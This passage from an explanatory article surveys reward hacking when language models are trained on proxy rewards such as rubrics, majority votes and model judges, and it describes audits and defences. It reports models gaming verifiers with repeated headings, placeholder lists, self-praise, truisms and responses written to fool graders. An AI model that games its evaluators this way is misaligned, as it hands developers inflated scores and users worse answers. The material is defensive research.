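- In between, the starting point decides.

For ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28.

They also analysed a bonus for rare answers, equal to c · ln(G/n), where G is the number of samples in the group and n is the number that gave the answer. If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven scores 1 + c · ln(8/7) and the eighth scores c · ln 8. The eighth scores higher if c is above 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. When all but one of G samples agree, the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1).

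The test used 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, the model settled on a single answer for 66 to 79 percent of the problems counted. With c at 0.6, just above the threshold, it did so for at most 2 percent.

| | Majority reward | Majority reward with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single answer is correct | 48.1% | 36.5% |
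| At least one of 32 answers is correct | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate model picks a correct answer from 32 | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept correct answers from disappearing, but the separate model still did better, at 60.3 percent, when it chose among the untrained model's answers. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their one-question model, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes the order of the answers. It can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the top answer. That requires a signal that distinguishes right from wrong, such as a verifier. Real training can do somewhat better because what a model learns from one problem carries over to others, as Wilson and colleagues found.

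### Internal Coherence Maximization

The best results for self-agreement come from a method that looks for agreement across different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It starts with a pile of unlabelled statements, such as solutions to maths problems, and searches for the set of true-or-false labels D with the highest score:

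U(D) = α · Σ log P(label i, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

The first part of the score, weighted by α, is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the rest. This favours labels that follow a single idea the model already has, such as mathematical correctness. The second part penalizes simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

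| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on ICM labels | Earlier method based on logical consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The reference labels were correct answers in the first two rows and ordinary human ratings in the third. Wen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, were so surprised that they reran the experiments with the labels deleted from the files. They also used ICM to train a reward model, then used that model to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. Another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, so this comparison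 also relies on a proxy.

ICM adds no new information about the world. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats it, along with debate and similar methods, as a way of keeping a model's answers close to those the pretrained model gives high probability. Any truth in the labels comes from the pretraining text, which often contains more than a hurried human rater knows. In one test of identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached 80 percent accuracy and people reached 60 percent.

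To show a limit of this method, the researchers imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked ICM to label which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the pretrained model identified that user's taste. How much the café owner values her evenings is the same kind of personal preference. ICM would label advice according to some general idea of good business advice, and the labels would be just as coherent even if she valued her evenings far more than most people do.

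Removing the penalty for contradictions made little difference on the misconceptions task. On the task of comparing replies, however, the search without the penalty almost always gave every pair the same label, which made the labels easy to predict but useless.

ICM could also settle on the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind on data with a prominent feature unrelated to truth, and all of them got worse. Some also performed poorly when one label was much more common than the other, and they were often overconfident on questions of value. Combining several predictors helped only partly. In business advice, the prominent feature could be a confident tone, and labels that tracked it would agree with one another very well. According to the paper, "failures could happen silently" when there are no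 correct answers to check the labels against.

### When agreement hides an error

Contradictions can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge. Before any training, Dragonevskiy tested a 7-billion-parameter model on several kinds of fact. The median bettor's profit was zero on capital cities, but 0.43 on which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 on which of two rivers is longer. Someone who saw only those numbers would know not to rely on the model to compare mountains, even without checking its answers against an atlas.

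Training the model against those contradictions could remove this warning without teaching it the height of any mountain. Even before training, some of the low scores were not reassuring. The same model was close to fully confident about nearly everything, including statements about invented people and places, and confident answers can be coherent even when there is no fact to know.

The café owner faces the same choice. She could average the adviser's two answers to get 65 and 35 percent, which pass every check on that pair but are badly wrong if the shop's real chance of meeting its target is 20 percent. If the contradiction instead prompts her to count passers-by for a fortnight and give the adviser the count, its new answers may also add up to 100 percent, but they will now reflect evidence about Mill Street. Training on real outcomes may work similarly, since it made the forecasting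 model of Chandak and colleagues more consistent as well as more accurate.

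## Auditing a proxy in use and limiting gaming

A proxy score can keep rising while the answers get worse, so a developer needs a second measure of quality that is not used in training.

### The audit, step by step

1. *Choose a measure that training never uses.* For the café question, this could be a group of people who run small shops. They would get the owner's documents but no rubric, and pick the better of two answers. The test questions should also stay out of training.
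2. *Record it before training.* Save the original model's answers and find out how often the judges agree about them. If they agree no more often than chance, their later verdicts will mean little.
3. *Track both scores at each checkpoint.* A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from partway through training.
4. *Stop when the scores part.* Decide in advance how large a fall counts, then go back to the checkpoint with the best hidden score.
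5. *Read the answers that gained most.* Sort them by how much their proxy score rose, and look for habits they share.

In *Rubric Dropout*, for example, researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. In the largest medical run, both scores rose until about step 240. Sonnet's score then peaked at 31.2 percent and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72 percent. In science, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

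The gap between the two scores proves little, because Sonnet may simply score more strictly, but constant strictness wouldn't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. Sonnet's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, which is one reason the researchers also looked at the late answers. They found mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every late answer hit the length limit.

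Developers who train on rubrics can also watch for the warning signs that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed, the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the judges compare each new checkpoint with the best earlier one. If the two are equally good, the new one should win 50 percent of the time. To detect a fall to a win rate of p, the developer needs about

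n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p) ]²

comparisons, each on a different question. The 1.96 allows a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size (statisticians call this 80 percent power).

| True win rate of the new checkpoint | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- |
| 48% | about 4,900 |
| 45% | about 780 |
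| 40% | about 190 |
| 22% | about 20 |

The last row is roughly what Mahmoud and colleagues found when judges who hadn't seen the rubric compared the team's trained medical model with the original. Checking two dozen questions would have been enough to catch that, but a slow decline is much harder to detect.

At the prices in *Rubric Dropout*, 780 comparisons by Sonnet would cost about $13, assuming 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output for each. Meta's researchers cited an estimate of $4 for a person to check one response, so 780 human comparisons of two responses would cost about $6,200. Repeating them every 20 steps for 600 steps would cost about $187,000. A sensible compromise is to use a model judge during training and people for the final choice of checkpoint.

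Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Over 30 independent checks, an unchanged model would have about a 53 percent chance of appearing significantly worse at least once. Requiring two bad results in a row reduces this to about 2 percent, but delays detection of a real decline.

### Changing the answer to test the verifier

A *stress test* changes an answer in a way that should have a predictable effect on its score. For example, if a developer changes an answer's form but keeps its content, the score should stay the same. If the café answer scores 0.9 with headings and bullet points, but 0.6 when somebody rewrites it as plain paragraphs with the same facts and reasoning, then a third of its original score came from the layout.

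The opposite test is to damage an answer's content and check that its score falls. *RubricRobustness* does this to answers that a rubric grader has already scored, by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text.

The *Evaluator Stress Test* (2026) uses the first idea, changing form while keeping content. Its headline results for game-like environments are 78.4 percent precision (the share of its alarms that were right) and 81.7 percent recall (the share of real cases it caught). But an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), attributed the same two figures to a different method, a set of six detectors. The figures are therefore weak evidence that changing the form of an answer catches gaming in written advice.

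The earlier version covered 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid mazes. Three experts labelled 2,156 training episodes as gaming or not, and the researchers compared the detectors' output with these labels. One detector flags an episode when the ratio of proxy reward to true reward departs from its usual value. Another flags a sharp fall in the correlation between the two. Both detectors work only where the true reward is known, as it is in a game, so a café owner couldn't use them.

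Precision also depends on how common gaming is. If gaming occurred in 200 of 1,000 test episodes, a detector with these figures would catch 163 of them and raise 45 false alarms. If it occurred in only 10, the same detector would catch about 8 and raise about 56 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be real.

### Planting a known bias

Developers rarely know which biases a verifier has, or when a model began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. The model trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

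They tested four features on each of two datasets, using a 4-billion-parameter model. They counted gaming as having started once the bonus had raised the total score well above the ordinary score and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. The *odds ratio* in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in worse ones during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in the good answers.

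| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| | A particular structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| | Blessings | – | Did not begin |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| | A particular structure | – | Did not begin |

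Training exposed the bias in six of the eight settings. It did so sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers, presumably because ordinary training was reinforcing the feature anyway. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but an audit that ended after 400 steps would have missed self-praise on both datasets.

The damage could be large. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the model trained without a planted bias.

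Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that reads the training logs without access to the separate scores. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs and narrows down when its use rose sharply. In the six runs with gaming, the detector's best version placed the start of gaming an average of 20 steps from the reference point, with most of that error coming from one run. The best general coding agent was off by an average of 33 steps. Simpler monitors, which evaluated each step separately, missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

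These were single, planted biases in one small model, and real verifiers have many at once. The comparison also includes only runs where gaming occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Still, a developer could use the method to test an audit, for example by adding a small secret bonus for ending business advice with "Wishing you every success" and seeing whether the auditors notice.

### Hiding some of the criteria

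A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* addresses this by ignoring a random selection of each rubric's criteria, often 30 or 50 percent, and redrawing the selection at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The method needs no extra calls to the verifier.

The table gives Sonnet's scores. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

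| Subject and model size | Best score, full rubric | Late score, full rubric | Late score, half the criteria hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the largest science run, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. By Sonnet's standard, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited more than a third of the criteria in that run. In the medical run, hiding 60 percent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none.

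In every row, stopping at the peak with the full rubric would have given a better model than training longer with dropout. The peak score is slightly inflated because it is the best of 30 noisy scores, but in science the difference is at least 10 points. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

The medical gains are also less reliable than they look. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and when the 4B medical run with half the criteria hidden was repeated, it scored 23.1. That is about the same as with the full rubric, so the three-point gain disappeared. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

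Dropout works poorly when two criteria are nearly the same. Suppose the café rubric has one item for comparing rent with profit and another for weighing the rent against earnings. If each has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25 percent of the time, and otherwise the same shortcut still earns points. A variant groups criteria with similar wording and hides or keeps each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, though the largest gain again depends on which of two repeated runs one picks.

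### Using programs first and hiding the answer

A verifier given the right answer may read it into a response that doesn't contain it. If the rubric includes the fact that the lease runs for twenty-four months, the verifier may give credit for "check how long the lease runs".

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* splits grading by type of criterion. For a criterion with a definite answer, a language model only extracts a value from the response, without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. In the café case, the language model would extract "twelve months", and the program would compare 12 with 24 and mark the criterion as failed. A judge model scores the remaining criteria. The method was designed for questions about images, and it hides the image from both models so they can't work out the answer themselves.

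The researchers tested their verifier on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 bad ones. The last three columns give the share of criteria that bad responses wrongly passed.

| Verifier | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Verifier also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
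| No limits on what it sees | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to compare values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions of the verifier look equally good on ordinary responses. They differ only on the kind of unusual responses that might emerge during training, so a developer who tested only ordinary responses would have no reason to prefer one version.

The full method still passes 18 percent of the criteria in responses written to fool it. The figure is 21.4 percent for criteria with definite answers, higher than for those left to the judge. These responses can mislead the language model that extracts the value, even though they can't influence the program that checks it.

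Models trained with the full method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. This comparison tests the whole method, including a rule that failing one essential criterion reduces the reward to zero. About 61 percent of the criteria in the verifier's test data had answers a program could compare. Business advice would have fewer such criteria, mainly about rents, dates and sums.

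### Staying close to ordinary answers

Proxies are usually chosen because they work on ordinary answers, so another approach is to penalize the model for moving away from those. Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much protection this gives. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour. Measure gains in standard deviations of the reference policy's rewards. Then

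true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. For a language model, 1 + χ² is how many times more likely the trained model is, on average, to give one of its own answers than the reference model is to give that same answer. If the proxy has risen by one standard deviation, the formula guarantees a true improvement as long as this average stays below 3.8 for a correlation of 0.8, or below 2.1 for a correlation of 0.3.

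These limits are strict for long answers. If each of 200 tokens becomes only 1 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes 7.3 times more likely. Training beyond the limit may still help, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The researchers compared two kinds of penalty in the five settings where optimizing the proxy alone had done worse than the reference policy. The usual kind penalizes the policy for choosing different actions from the reference, and the other penalizes it for reaching situations that the reference rarely reaches. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, these are the same, so that row compares two formulas for distance from the reference. Higher numbers are better.

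| Setting | Reference policy | Usual penalty | Penalty on unusual situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Insulin dosing shows why the second penalty can matter. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change in behaviour, but the effects add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. An adviser that talks to an owner over many months could drift in a similar way.

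The table uses the best of several penalty strengths for each setting, which could only be chosen using the true reward. Calculating the strength the theorem suggests requires the correlation. Nobody has either for the café question, so a developer would have to set the penalty using the hidden measure from the audit. The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults, so if ordinary advice omits wages, staying close to it will not add them.

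### Random human audits

People can read a random sample of answers that the model cannot recognise in advance. If a bad habit appears in 2 percent of answers, a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. At $4 per answer, the sample costs $600. If the habit appears in one answer in a thousand, the chance drops to 14 percent.

A reader may miss a case even when it is in the sample. One who recognises the problem half the time has only a 78 percent chance of catching a habit that appears in 2 percent of cases.

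Developers could include the audit in the reward by penalizing answers that fail it. But if gaming adds 0.1 to the reward and reviewers check 1 percent of answers, the penalty would have to be about 10 to cancel the gain, even if the reviewers never miss anything. Rare penalties that large make training unstable, and the model would also start learning what the reviewers tend to overlook. Keeping audits out of the reward avoids these problems, but such audits don't deter gaming by themselves, so someone has to act on the findings.

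### When a second check helps

Suppose a developer combines several proxies. Here are five problems an answer to the café owner could have, and the checks that would catch them.

| Problem | Claim check | Rubric | Scored sales forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the lease as twelve months, not twenty-four | Yes, with the draft lease | Only if a criterion states the true length | No |
| Leaves out wages | No | Yes, if its author thought of them | No |
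| Forecasts sales that are far too high | No | No, if any estimate earns credit | Yes, over many similar shops |
| Adds ten truisms | No, they raise the score | Usually not | No |
| Never asks about her evenings | No | Only with a criterion for it | No |

The claim check and the rubric complement each other on the first two problems, provided that the claim check includes the lease and the rubric mentions wages. If a language model without the lease both wrote the rubric and ran the claim check, the two would miss the same errors, so their agreement would add no evidence. An answer made up of ten truisms could pass all three checks, so the developer also needs someone to judge the answer as a whole.

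The benefit of using two checks depends on how often they miss the same bad answers. If each misses 20 percent of bad answers, the share missed by both is 4 percent when their misses are independent, 12 percent when the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 20 percent when they are identical. Training makes the problem worse because it rewards the bad answers that both checks miss.

A separate judge is not always independent enough. On the instruction-following dataset, Wang and colleagues found that the model trained to praise itself scored 23.7 on a strict test of whether it followed instructions, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. An auditor relying on Arena-Hard would have chosen the model that was worse at following instructions. The researchers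 suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features as the biased verifier.

If a developer sums the scores from several checks, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. In factuality training, for example, irrelevant facts outweighed the relevance term. Requiring an answer to pass every check prevents this, but it also rejects more good answers. If three checks each wrongly fail 10 percent of good answers, and their errors are independent, about 27 percent of good answers receive no reward.

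### Can any evaluator keep up?

The evidence here mostly supports the pessimistic view that these measures only delay the problem, because a strong enough optimizer will find the flaws in any fixed evaluator. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, reaches the same conclusion about coding rewards. Scores fell even with dropout, and the best verifier for image questions still gave credit to responses written to fool it. Replacing the verifier with the hidden judge wouldn't solve the problem, since the hidden judge would then become the target, as Laidlaw and colleagues found with their "true" chatbot reward.

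Developers can update a verifier during training by finding out what the model has learned to exploit, repairing the verifier and continuing training. The rubric studies by Rezaei and colleagues and by Fan and Yoon give this approach some support, since revising the rubric during training generally worked better than keeping it fixed.

Neither study shows that renewal can keep pace indefinitely, and both used small models. Shihab and colleagues cut the frequency of gaming by up to 54.6 percent in controlled tests, but warn that this is harder in practice, partly because behaviour shifts and systems adapt to the detectors. Renewal may work better when the evaluator improves along with the model. In the image experiments, the models that wrote the rubrics stayed the same, which the researchers name as a possible bottleneck.

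Each time developers use the audit's hidden questions to choose a checkpoint or repair a criterion, they fit their decisions a little more closely to those questions, which slightly inflates the hidden score. They should therefore replace some of the questions regularly and keep a final set that they use only once.

Developers need reports from clients to find errors that aren't evident from the answers alone, such as the wrong length for a lease. If an owner finds out after a year that she can't leave the unit, developers can add a criterion about checking the break clause and put a similar case, with the lease attached, among the hidden questions.
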